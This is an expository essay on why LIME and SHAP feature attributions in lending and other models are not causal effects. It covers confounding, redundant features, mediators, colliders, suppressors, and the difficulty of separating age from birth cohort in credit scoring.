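Here b is the effect of automatic payment, c is the effect of steady income, and e collects other influences that average zero among both users and non-users. Average repayment among users is a + b + c · E[U | X = 1]. Among the others it is a + c · E[U | X = 0]. Subtracting one from the other gives

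observed slope = b + c × d

where d = E[U | X = 1] − E[U | X = 0], the difference between the two groups in how common steady income is. Statisticians call c × d the *omitted-variable bias*. If X is a quantity such as income, d is the slope from a regression of U on X. If the model includes other features, d is that slope with the other features held fixed.

In World 2, the formula gives 0 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. In World 3, it gives −0.05 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.20. (Holland's version, in the first section's example of automatic payments, had the bias as a single term. Here it splits into two parts that a lender can think about separately.)

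The sign reverses when the bias is larger than the effect and has the opposite sign. When the true effect is small, a small bias is enough. In World 3, steady income raises repayment by 50 points, so the sign reverses once users are more than 10 points more likely than the others to have a steady income.

A lender can also use the formula to work out how strong a confounder would have to be. For a single yes/no confounder to produce the whole gap of 0.20, c × d must equal 0.20. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so each must be at least 0.20. A trait that raises repayment by only 5 percentage points therefore cannot produce the whole gap, however unevenly it is distributed between the two groups. Several modest confounders together still can, so ruling out each one separately is not enough.

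The two factors also explain why a list of important features is not a list of confounders. A feature can matter a lot to repayment and still cause no bias if it is equally common among users and non-users. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes using SHAP to interpret a prediction from identifying which variables bias an estimated effect. For the second task, it applies Shapley values to the confounding bias instead of the prediction.

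The reversal can be much larger than in World 3. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. A model trained on these patients would correctly predict better survival for those on the drug, but a hospital that gave it to everyone for that reason would lower survival.

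Premise 4 can also fail without a confounder, if the feature is an effect of the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimates may be good, but giving a student extra marks won't change how long she studied. Lenders mostly avoid this problem by using features recorded on the day of the application, before anyone has repaid or defaulted.

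### Features that carry the same information

A different problem arises among features that the lender does record. Suppose the file contains both monthly income and monthly salary deposits, which are nearly the same number for everyone. Each extra 1,000 of income raises repayment by 0.04, and deposits have no effect of their own. A linear model can give income a weight of 0.04 and deposits a weight of 0, or the reverse, or give each 0.02, and its predictions will be almost identical in all three cases.

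*Regularisation*, a penalty on complexity that keeps a model from fitting noise, often determines the choice between them. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so it favours an even split, because 0.02² + 0.02² is half of 0.04². The lasso penalises their absolute sizes, which add up to 0.04 in each case, so small accidents in the data determine which feature it keeps. Neither penalty depends on what causes the outcome. If the lasso keeps deposits, a faithful explanation will give the weight to deposits, but a lender that persuades borrowers to route more money through their accounts will gain nothing.

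A feature that summarises several causes can even get a higher attribution than any of them. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) constructed a target T by adding three independent causes and some noise, then made another variable, S, from the same causes and separate noise. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T. They used Shapley values to divide the model's R², the share of the variation in T that it accounts for, among the four variables. S got 0.255, while each real cause got 0.165.

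This happened even though S adds nothing once the model has all three causes, because R² is 0.75 with or without it. S still gets credit because Shapley values average over models with different subsets of the variables, and on its own S accounts for 56% of the variation, compared with 25% for any single cause. Ma and Tourani prove that, under their assumptions, a variable that adds nothing to at least one subset of the other variables cannot be a direct cause or direct effect of the target. S adds nothing to the subset of all three causes, but its Shapley value of 0.255 doesn't show that.

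The result applies less directly to LIME and to SHAP's marginal method, which explain one finished model. An unpenalised linear regression on all four variables would give S a weight near zero, and so would an explanation of that model. A lasso penalty would again favour S, because reproducing the sum of the causes takes a weight of 1 on each cause but only a single weight of 1 on S. Ma and Tourani also say that their examples prove only that such rankings are possible, and they leave open how common these rankings are.

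Redundancy is easier to deal with than an unrecorded confounder. If income and deposits sometimes differ, a lender with enough loans can see which one predicts repayment when they do. It can't if the columns are exact copies. In the three worlds, no number of loans would show the lender what causes repayment.

### A simulated subscription business

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg, show both problems with a simulation in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. They generated data for 10,000 customers of an invented business and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. The model used XGBoost, a popular algorithm that combines many small decision trees.

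The authors gave the model eight features but withheld how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into, both of which also affected renewal. Because they wrote the simulation, they could measure true effects directly. They set a feature to a chosen value for every customer, regenerated everything that depends on it, and compared renewal rates.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
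| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewal | none |
| Discount | bigger discount, less renewal | small and positive |
| Ad spending | more spending, more renewal | none |
| Economy | better economy, more renewal | positive, as in the SHAP values |

Discount, ad spending and bugs reported were the model's three most important features, and the pattern for each was wrong as a causal claim.

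Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. They renew because they need the product. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes a customer slightly less likely to renew.

The discounts illustrate the omitted-variable formula. Salespeople in the simulation give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less. According to the simulation's code, raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% increases the log odds of renewal by 0.175. One extra unit of product need, about one standard deviation, directly increases them by 1.26. The bias from omitting need therefore outweighs the discount's benefit and makes its estimated effect negative.

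The weight on ad spending is misleading for a different reason, since the file contains all the information the model needed. The business spends more on customers who use the product a lot and on those who upgraded recently, and both usage and upgrades affect renewal. But ad spending summarises the two in one number, much as S does in Ma and Tourani's example, so a regularised model tends to rely on it.

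Double machine learning adjusts for confounders only if they are recorded in the data. It correctly finds no evidence that ad spending affects renewal, but it still estimates a large negative effect for discounts because the data do not include product need.

The ad-spending error is probably the most dangerous of the three. It sounds like common sense that advertising increases renewals, so a company might discover its mistake only after spending the money. The result for bugs is strange enough that someone would investigate before telling engineers to add bugs to keep customers. A strange result also exposed a real error. Zhao and Hastie recount a study by Caruana and colleagues in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. So a lender shouldn't take a plausible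 sign as evidence that an attribution is causal.

Of these four features, only the economy receives a correct attribution. The simulation draws it independently of the other recorded features and of product need, so its attribution is unbiased and is not split with another feature. Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon in real data. They designed the simulation to contain these failures, so three errors out of four is not an estimate of how often attributions mislead in practice.

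### When the causal reading is correct

The causal reading was right for the economy, so one might object that a careful lender could work out when such readings are right. Zhao and Hastie give a precise answer for *partial dependence plots*, which show how a model's average score changes with one feature. To find the plot's value for "yes" on automatic payment, an analyst enters "yes" for every borrower, leaves their other entries unchanged and averages the model's scores.

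They noticed that this is the same calculation as a formula by Pearl for estimating causal effects:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The sum runs over all the combinations of other features. If the model outputs the true averages E[Y | X = x, Z = z], the right-hand side is the partial dependence. The formula is valid when Z satisfies the *back-door criterion*, which has two parts:

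- Z contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly.
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a route through the causal graph, along arrows in either direction, that starts with an arrow into X.

One back-door path is automatic payment ← steady income → repayment. Including steady income in Z blocks it. The first part of the criterion keeps consequences of X out of Z because holding them fixed can hide some of X's effect or create false associations.

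The same answer applies to LIME in simple cases. For a yes/no feature in an additive model, LIME's weight is the difference between the feature's two partial dependence values, again apart from shrinkage. So if the model is right and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, the weight is the feature's average causal effect.

Suppose the lender in World 3 starts recording whether borrowers have a steady income and retrains its model. The model now learns all four repayment rates. Among borrowers with a steady income, 93% repay with automatic payment and 98% without it. Among the others, the rates are 43% and 48%. The average score is 0.775 with "yes" entered for everyone and 0.825 with "no", so LIME's weight for automatic payment goes from +0.20 to −0.05. A million more rows without the income column could not have made this change. In World 2 the new column would bring the weight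 to zero, and in World 1 the weight would stay at +0.20.

But the lender still has to believe that steady income is the only confounder. If there is another, such as how organised a borrower is, the three worlds are again possible among borrowers with the same income. The criterion also applies to one feature at a time. Holding the other columns fixed may be right for automatic payment but wrong for age, so a reader cannot treat every attribution in a list as an effect.

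The analyst doesn't always need to record the confounder itself. In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, nobody can see which patients are resistant, but the doctors' decisions depend only on blood pressure and chance. Blood pressure therefore blocks the path from the drug back to resistance and on to survival. Averaging over patients with and without high blood pressure gives the correct survival rates of 25% and 40%. Similarly, a lender that knows exactly how its staff decide whom to enrol may need to record only the information they used.

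Zhao and Hastie tried the approach on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, homes farther from the main employment centres cost more. When they varied distance in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and kept the other features unchanged, the predicted price fell with distance, with most of the fall very close to the centres. They interpreted the fall as causal. Air pollution seemed to make little difference to prices until it passed a certain level, where prices dropped. They could not say whether pollution caused the drop or some confounding remained.

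They write that the causal assumptions in these examples rest only on their "subjective judgment". Someone has to supply premise 4, and they at least say what they assumed. They also warn that such plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

A method with "causal" in its name doesn't necessarily supply the premise either. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, use "causal attribution" to mean the effect of each input on the model's output. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) uses a causal model to let other features respond when one changes, but its plots also show only the model's output. Inferring effects on repayment from effects on the model's output requires premises 2 and 3 and the assumption that no confounder is missing.

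The safest case is a feature that the lender has randomised, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Only the coin has an arrow into automatic payment, so there are no back-door paths, and d is zero for every confounder, including ones nobody has thought of. In World 3, 69% of each group would have a steady income, and recorded repayment would be 77.5% with automatic payment and 82.5% without. In World 2 both repayment figures would be 80%, and in World 1 they would still be 90% and 70%, so the lender could tell the worlds apart without recording anyone's income.

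A model trained on those records could give automatic payment a weight close to the true effect, as long as its other features date from before the coin flip and regularisation doesn't shrink a 5-point effect to zero. The weights on age and income may still be confounded, because the lender did not randomise those features. The lender also no longer needs the model or LIME to estimate the effect of automatic payment, since comparing the two repayment rates is enough.

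## Mediators, colliders and suppressors

Even if a lender has recorded every confounder, the weight on a feature depends on which other features the model contains. In an invented population, the repayment rate rises by 0.002 for each year of a borrower's age and by 0.01 for each year of credit history. Older people have had longer to open accounts, so credit history is on average 0.6 years longer for each year of age.

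A linear model with both features gives age a weight of 0.002. If the lender leaves history out, the weight on age becomes 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.008. Neither model is wrong, but being ten years older raises the prediction by 2 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second.

SHAP attributions change in the same way. Suppose a borrower is ten years younger than average and has a typical history for her age. Both models score her 0.08 below average. SHAP attributes −0.02 to age and −0.06 to history with the first model, and the whole −0.08 to age with the second. A lender could make age look unimportant by adding features that age affects.

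### Direct and total effects

The *total effect* of age is the change in repayment when age changes and everything that depends on age changes with it. Writing A for age and H for length of history, the total effect of one year is

E[Y | do(A = a + 1)] − E[Y | do(A = a)] = 0.008

A *direct effect* is the change when age changes but some outside action holds the mediators fixed:

E[Y | do(A = a + 1, H = h)] − E[Y | do(A = a, H = h)] = 0.002

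A direct effect always depends on which mediators are held fixed. If age also affects repayment through savings, adding savings to the model will change the weight on age again.

The omitted-variable formula, b + c × d, applies here too. In the automatic-payments example, c × d was a bias, because steady income affected who signed up. Here it is part of the effect of age, because age affects history. The data can look the same in both cases, and only the direction of an arrow in the causal graph determines whether leaving the feature out biases the estimate or corrects it.

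The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect of a year were −0.002, the total effect would be −0.002 + 0.006 = 0.004, so the model with both features would give age a negative weight although ageing improves repayment. A feature can also have zero weight and still be a cause. If the direct effect were zero, the weight would be zero, but each year of age would still raise repayment by 0.006 through history.

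Someone who wonders whether today's young borrowers will become more reliable needs the total effect of age. The direct effect is the effect of getting older without gaining any credit history, which rarely happens.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) described the common mistake of interpreting all the coefficients from a single regression in the same way. The name comes from a convention in epidemiology papers, where the first table usually describes the people in the study and the second often lists the coefficients. Readers tend to make the mistake because the coefficients appear side by side.

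Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, infection and stroke, and smoking affects infection and stroke, so the regression includes all three variables. Even if this causal graph is complete and the regression is correct, the coefficients measure different kinds of effect. The HIV coefficient measures the total effect of infection on stroke. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect smoking has by making infection more likely, and the age coefficient leaves out any effect age has through smoking or infection.

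The loan model has the same problem. Its weight on history, 0.01, is a total effect, because the model already includes age, the only confounder. Its weight on age, 0.002, is only a direct effect. A reader who compares them will conclude that a year of history matters five times as much as a year of age, but the total effects are 0.01 and 0.008.

*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the causal-graph software DAGitty, warns that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total effect. Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each effect. The model for HIV includes HIV, smoking and age, the model for smoking includes smoking and age, and the model for age includes only age. LIME can't be used this way, because it explains one finished model and lists the weights together. In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) found that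 it was still common in published work to interpret several coefficients from one model as total effects.

### How a collider creates an association

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking coefficient is wrong because the new variable confounds it. The age coefficient is also wrong, even though the new variable is unrelated to age. This happens because the regression holds smoking fixed, and smoking is a collider, a common effect of age and the new variable.

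The loan example can show how large this error might be. Suppose that, at every age, half of borrowers had parents who helped them open a first account. This help adds four years to their credit history and raises their repayment rate by 8 percentage points, perhaps because the same parents lend them money in a bad month. The lender does not record any of the parents' help. Other influences, unrelated to the rest, add further variation in the length of credit history, with a standard deviation of two years.

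A linear regression on age and history now gives history a weight of 0.02 and age a weight of −0.004. The direct effect of age is still 0.002 and its total effect is still 0.008, so the weight has the wrong sign for both. Among borrowers with equally long histories, the younger ones must have started at an earlier age, so more of them had help from their parents. That help makes them repay more often, and because the regression leaves it out, the weight on age includes some of its effect.

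A regression on age alone would still give the correct total effect of 0.008. The lender made the weight on age misleading by adding an accurate and useful feature. Loan approval is also a collider, and a file that contains only approved borrowers holds it fixed.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example with exact numbers. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the rule

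glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, carbohydrates average 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15% of people have diabetes, whatever they had for breakfast. But for patients whose glucose is 130, the rule implies very different probabilities:

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes when glucose is 130 |
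| :--- | :--- |
| 30 | 97% |
| 60 | 21% |
| 90 | 0.2% |

When a big breakfast explains a high blood sugar reading, the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes. A good model will use this information, and Shapley values give large breakfasts a negative attribution. A careless reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

In their second example, a real risk factor gets the wrong sign. The simulated probability of diabetes rises with body mass index (BMI), from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The model also uses glucose and average blood sugar, both of which depend on BMI and diabetes. At a given blood sugar level, a high BMI accounts for part of the reading, so diabetes is less likely. The Shapley values for high BMI are therefore negative, even though BMI on its own is positively associated with diabetes.

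Martin and Haufe propose a different calculation, causal context Shapley or *cc-Shapley*. Ordinary Shapley values treat the features already revealed as observed, whereas cc-Shapley treats them as set from outside:

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here X is the feature of interest and S is the set of other features. Setting glucose from outside cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes, so its value is no longer evidence about either. The attribution for carbohydrates then becomes zero, and the one for BMI becomes positive.

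They also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features each and checked how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient by a large amount, but setting it did not change the coefficient.

The correction depends on knowing the causal graph. An algorithm could recover the graph from the data in the linear simulations, but Martin and Haufe say that this is difficult in general and often takes expert knowledge. A cc-Shapley value is also not a causal effect. In the breakfast example, glucose keeps a positive value because it is a symptom of diabetes, but lowering it would not cure the disease.

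### A feature that only removes noise

The carbohydrates in the breakfast example are a *suppressor*: a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The simplest case has two features. Let y be the outcome, and let

x₁ = y + noise
x₂ = the same noise

The first feature, x₁, predicts y imperfectly. The second, x₂, is independent of y, so it predicts nothing on its own. But x₁ − x₂ = y exactly, so the best linear model gives the features weights of 1 and −1. By the size of their weights, they are equally important.

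The noise in the two features need not be identical. If it has standard deviation s₁ in x₁ and s₂ in x₂, with correlation c, the best guess at the noise in x₁ is (c × s₁ / s₂) × x₂. The model should subtract that guess, so the weight on x₂ is −c × s₁ / s₂ times the weight on x₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the real signal. The ratio is this high because x₂ varies much less than x₁. Per standard deviation, the suppressor's weight is a little over half the signal's, which is still large for a feature unrelated to the outcome.

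Age can play this role in lending. Imagine that typical savings are 10,000 at age 25 and rise by 1,000 a year. At every age, half of borrowers are careful and have 5,000 more than is typical, and the other half are careless and have 5,000 less. Careful borrowers repay 95% of the time and careless ones 75%. Neither age nor savings affects repayment:

```
careful habits → repayment
careful habits → savings ← age
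```

The repayment rate is 85% at every age, so age is not even associated with repayment. But someone with 15,000 in savings is careful if she is 25 and careless if she is 35. A model that knows both features can therefore identify the careful borrowers:

score = 0.85 + 0.02 × (savings in thousands − age + 15)

The weight on age is −0.02 per year, the same size as the weight on 1,000 of savings. Changing the age entry from 25 to 35 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.75. So a non-zero weight does not establish that a feature is even associated with the outcome, let alone that it causes the outcome.

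Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. Savings are a common effect of age and habits, so holding savings fixed links age to habits and, through habits, to repayment. The model fails the back-door criterion for age because age affects savings.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out how popular explanation methods behave in the two-feature case when the noise is correlated. The methods that credit the suppressor include gradients, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature), partial dependence plots, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the input that would change the decision). SHAP also credits it, with either the marginal or the conditional method.

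The loan example shows how differently the two versions of SHAP do this. Suppose the average applicant is 40 years old and has savings of 25,000. A 25-year-old with savings of 15,000 scores 0.95, which is 0.10 above average. The marginal method gives her +0.30 for her age and −0.20 for her savings. The conditional method gives her +0.05 for each, if half of all applicants with savings of 15,000 are careful. Both methods count her age in her favor, although young people in this population repay no more often than anyone else.

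LIME is also on the list, but the argument for it is indirect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues rely on Garreau and von Luxburg's result that LIME's weights roughly follow a linear model's slopes, and a suppressor has a nonzero slope. That result covers LIME without bins, but the default version also gives a suppressor weight unless the applicant's bin makes that weight zero.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) supports this with experiments on 100 simulated datasets of small images in two classes. Some pixels carried information about the class, while others contained only noise that was also mixed with the signal in other pixels. The researchers measured how well each method ranked the informative pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME, with binning turned off, levelled off at around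 0.6 even when the classifier was almost always right.

*Pattern*, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, came close to a perfect ranking. So did FIRM, which measures how much the average score varies with a feature. In the two-feature case, both give the suppressor exactly zero. They use the training data to check whether people with different values of a feature get different scores on average. In the loan example, the average score is 0.85 at every age, so both methods would assign age no importance. They would still assign importance to a confounded feature, such as automatic payment in World 2, because it is associated with repayment.

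Nonlinear models have the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes an example in which the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one of the signals plus or minus some noise, and a third contains only the noise. LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave the third feature substantial importance. A correction called PatternLocal, which combines LIME's weights with the correlations in the training data, reduced that importance almost to zero.

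*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) turns these results into a test, the *statistical association property*. A method passes if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the outcome, and LIME and SHAP fail. But in the example with two hidden signals, none of the three features is associated with the label on its own, so a method that strictly followed the rule would wrongly give no importance to the two features that contain the signals.

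### Is the fault in the reading?

A defender of LIME can reply that suppressors do matter to the model. The applicant's score falls by 20 points when someone changes her age entry from 25 to 35, so an explanation that gave age a weight of zero would misinform her about the model. On this view, the weight is correct, and a reader who takes it as a fact about borrowers is mistaken.

This is a correct defence of the method's arithmetic. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues themselves distinguish a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the outcome, and a suppressor influences the decision without being statistically related to the outcome. Gjølbye and colleagues fit their correction to the output of LIME's local formula instead of the true labels, because using the labels "would explain the task, not the model".

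But accepting that reply means giving up the causal reading, and it also weakens a use that LIME's inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, recommended. In their example, a doctor sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and then decides whether to trust it. The doctor would compare the explanation with medical knowledge about which symptoms go with flu. If the model uses a suppressor, the doctor will see a large weight on something unrelated to the illness, and may reject a good model or wrongly conclude that the two are related.

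The reply also assumes that attributions reflect what a model has learned, which is not always true for images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five image attribution methods, not including LIME, highlighted a watermark almost regardless of whether it had been informative in training.

Even a correct weight does not show why the model uses a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected attribute, such as sex or race, only to remove its influence from other features. The lender's model gives the same average score at every age, but an auditor who saw the weight of −0.02 on age might accuse the lender of penalising older applicants and tell it to delete the age field. If the lender then refitted a linear model to savings alone, and ages had a standard deviation of ten years, each 1,000 of savings would add 0.004 to the score.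 Applicants aged 35 would then score 4 points higher, on average, than applicants aged 25, although both groups repay equally often.

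## Age and creditworthiness

A lender can enrol someone in automatic payments tomorrow, but nobody can turn a 26-year-old into a 36-year-old tomorrow. So it is not obvious what "the effect of age on repayment" would even be. Someone who thinks young borrowers are riskier might be making any of these comparisons:

- The lender sees the same application with a different age on it.
- Two people of different ages borrow today.
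- The same person borrows now or in ten years' time.

Changing the age on a loan application tests how the lender responds to age. If the lender rejects the application at 26 and approves it at 36, the age entry affected the decision. The entry can affect repayment only through what the lender does next, such as offering a lower interest rate that makes the instalments easier to pay. LIME makes this kind of comparison when it alters the age entry, but it tests a model instead of a lender.

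Experiments on discrimination work in the same way. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically black or white names and compared the callbacks. The study changed only a signal of race, and its result is informative because employers treat the name as a signal. Weinberger argues that this is the right experiment for detecting discrimination. A candidate who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the employer would have treated the same application differently had it signalled another race, not whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a person of that race. Similarly, a rejected 26-year-old who suspects age discrimination wants to know how the lender would have treated the same application from a 36-year-old, which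 is a separate question from how another ten years of work would have changed her application.

A person's race or age can affect a decision through more than the signal the decision-maker receives. In a simple model that Weinberger takes from Pearl, race affects hiring directly, through the employer's reaction, and indirectly, because earlier discrimination left the candidate with fewer qualifications. This employer's perception of her race did not affect her qualifications. Similarly, a young applicant's age can count against her both through the age entry and through her short credit history, which the loan officer's belief about her age did not cause.

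### Can age be a cause?

Holland, who named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, would say that a borrower's age is not a cause. He and the statistician Donald Rubin coined the motto "no causation without manipulation", which means that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Holland compares two explanations of a good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" is causal, since the teacher could have chosen not to. "Because she is a woman" describes an attribute, and can only mean that women did better than men on average. If age is also an attribute, "she defaulted because she was young" only restates the association between age and default.

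A related objection is that there may be too many ways to change a variable. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, describes an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined. Diet and exercise can bring someone to the same body mass index but leave them with different risks of dying, so researchers have to specify which change they mean. Ageing raises the same difficulty, because a person can spend the years between 26 and 36 in steady work, at university or in prison.

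Pearl replies that, by the same reasoning, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on the body, since the drugs and diets that lower it have different side effects, yet doctors still measure it. For Pearl, do(X = x) refers to an idealised change that need not be possible in practice.

Pearl (2019) argues in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that the effect of a change nobody can make, such as a change in a person's age, is useful because it constrains the effects of changes people can make. Suppose a government raises the minimum age for a credit card, and people are on average two years older when they first borrow as a result. If each year of age raises repayment by 0.8 percentage points, and the rule works only by making borrowers older, it will raise repayment by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points. If age has no effect, no such rule will raise repayment. A trial of the rule would also indirectly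 test the 0.8 figure, because a very different result would mean that some assumption was wrong.

Holland's objection seems weaker for age than for race or sex, because everyone who reaches 36 was once 26. Weinberger thinks it matters whether a variable can change independently of the person's other properties, not whether the person's identity stays the same. An experimenter can change the age at which someone borrows, but not without changing something else too. A lender could randomise this age by flipping a coin to decide whether each applicant gets a loan now or in ten years. But this would also randomise the year in which they borrow, so the people who waited would face the economy of 2036.

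### Ageing, birth year and who applies

Age is also unusual because nothing in a person's life causes it. It depends only on the date of birth and today's date, so the kind of confounding that misled the manager about automatic payment cannot arise here.

Only part of the gap in repayment between young and old comes from ageing, which brings changes such as higher income, more experience with bills and longer credit records. Part also comes from *birth cohort*, meaning that people born in different years had different starts in life, and part from who applies for loans at each age.

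Suppose that in 2026, 80% of a lender's borrowers aged 26 repay, compared with 90% of those aged 36. A model that uses only age will score the younger group 0.10 lower. In this invented population, the 10 points have four sources:

| Source of the gap | Points | Would a 26-year-old gain them by waiting ten years? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Income is higher at 36 | 2 | Yes |
| Experience and credit records are longer at 36 | 2 | Yes |
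| People born in 2000 started work with more debt than people born in 1990 | 3 | No |
| At 26, mostly people who are short of money apply; at 36, all sorts of people do | 3 | No |

A borrower who waits until she is 36 can expect her chance of repaying to rise by 4 points, not 10. (The 4 points are the total effect of ageing, since income, experience and credit records are all mediators.)

The lender could not work out this table from its 2026 records, because everyone who is 26 that year was born in about 2000. To block the path from birth year to repayment, the lender would have to compare people born in the same year, but on any one date those people are all the same age.

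Following people over time helps less than one might expect. Here is how often people in this population would repay if everyone took a loan, which removes the difference in who applies:

| | Aged 26 | Aged 36 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Born in 1990 | 86% (in 2016) | 90% (in 2026) |
| Born in 2000 | 83% (in 2026) | 87% (in 2036) |

These figures fit the explanation above, in which ten years of ageing add 4 points, being born ten years later takes away 3, and the calendar year has no effect. The figures would be the same if ageing had no effect, a growing economy added 4 points a decade, and being born ten years later took away 7.

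Let a be the change in repayment from being ten years older, p the change from ten calendar years passing, and c the change from being born ten years later. Following one cohort as it ages gives a + p, which is 4 here. Comparing the two ages in 2026 gives a − c, which is 7. Because age is the current year minus the year of birth, an analyst can add any number to a and c, and subtract it from p, without changing any prediction, so no amount of data will determine a. Data can show whether the effect of age is curved, for example by rising quickly until 30 and then levelling off, but not the slope of its linear part.

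An analyst can make more progress by measuring what the years stand for. If birth year matters only because of starting debt, and calendar year only because of unemployment, a model can include debt and unemployment instead of the years. The analyst has to defend both of these causal assumptions. A lender that only wants to forecast how today's 26-year-olds will repay at 36 has an easier task, because it needs the sum a + p, not a and p separately. It still has to assume that the next ten years will be like the last ten.

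### The Federal Reserve's study of credit records

Age is just as hard to separate from other features in real credit files. A 2003 law required the Federal Reserve to investigate whether credit scoring disadvantages particular groups, and the Federal Reserve Board published its findings in *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The Board's staff obtained the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from the credit-reporting agency TransUnion, as of June 2003 and again as of December 2004. They then added personal details, including age, from Social Security files.

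Each record came with 312 *credit characteristics*, summaries such as the number of accounts or the months since the last late payment. The staff used them to build a scoring model by the industry's usual method. The model predicted whether a person would fall ninety days or more behind on an account during the 18 months between the two dates. It had separate parts for people with very few accounts, people with serious problems on their records and people with clean records. Scores were percentiles from 0 to 100. Among the 232,467 people in the main analysis, the average score was about 32 for those under 30 and about 68 for those aged 62 or over.

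The staff wanted to know whether any characteristic was a *proxy* for age, meaning that it predicted repayment because it stood in for age. Characteristics that measure the length of a credit history were the obvious candidates. Some had correlations with age of about 0.4, which was higher than any characteristic's correlation with repayment.

To test this, the staff re-estimated the weights in "age-neutral" ways. In one version, they gave every age its own baseline, so that the other weights reflected differences between people of the same age. They left those baselines out when calculating the scores. In another version, they did the same using only people aged 40 or over. If a characteristic predicted repayment only as a proxy for age, its weight would fall to about zero.

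The average age of a person's accounts, by contrast, counted for more in the age-neutral models than in the ordinary one. Economists at the Board later published a comparison of typical values for young and old people with clean records. The most common range was 16 to 33 months for people under 30, and 110 to 152 months for people aged 62 or over. In the ordinary model, the older accounts added 0.72 to the log odds of good repayment, roughly doubling the odds. In the age-neutral models, they added about 0.97, multiplying the odds by about 2.6.

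The economists called this direction counterintuitive. Older people have older accounts and repay more reliably, so one would expect the weight on account age to include some of the credit for being older, and to shrink once the model accounts for age. In the omitted-variable formula, b + c × d, both c and d would be positive. But here b is about 0.97 and the ordinary weight is 0.72, so the bias is about −0.25. (The formula is only a rough guide to this kind of model.)

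Their explanation is that account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than among people of different ages. This may be because nearly every 22-year-old has new accounts, so new accounts reveal little about any one of them. At 50, new accounts are unusual and may mean that something went wrong earlier. A model without age has to give both people the same number of points for account age, so the points are a compromise between the two cases. The invented example in the previous section had the same pattern, since savings of 15,000 meant something different at 25 than at 35.

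The ordinary model slightly favoured the young. In the version with a baseline for every age, average scores fell by 0.4 points for people under 30 and rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 or over, according to the Federal Reserve Board. These changes are small compared with the gap of about 35 points between the two groups. The same exercise for race and sex barely changed average scores.

The Board also reports that people aged 23 to 29 repaid somewhat better than their age-neutral scores predicted, while people aged 19 to 22 did worse. If a lender added age to such a model, the weight for a 26-year-old might therefore be positive, even though people under 30 have a worse repayment record as a group. A reader who took that weight to describe young borrowers in general would wrongly conclude that they repay better than older borrowers.

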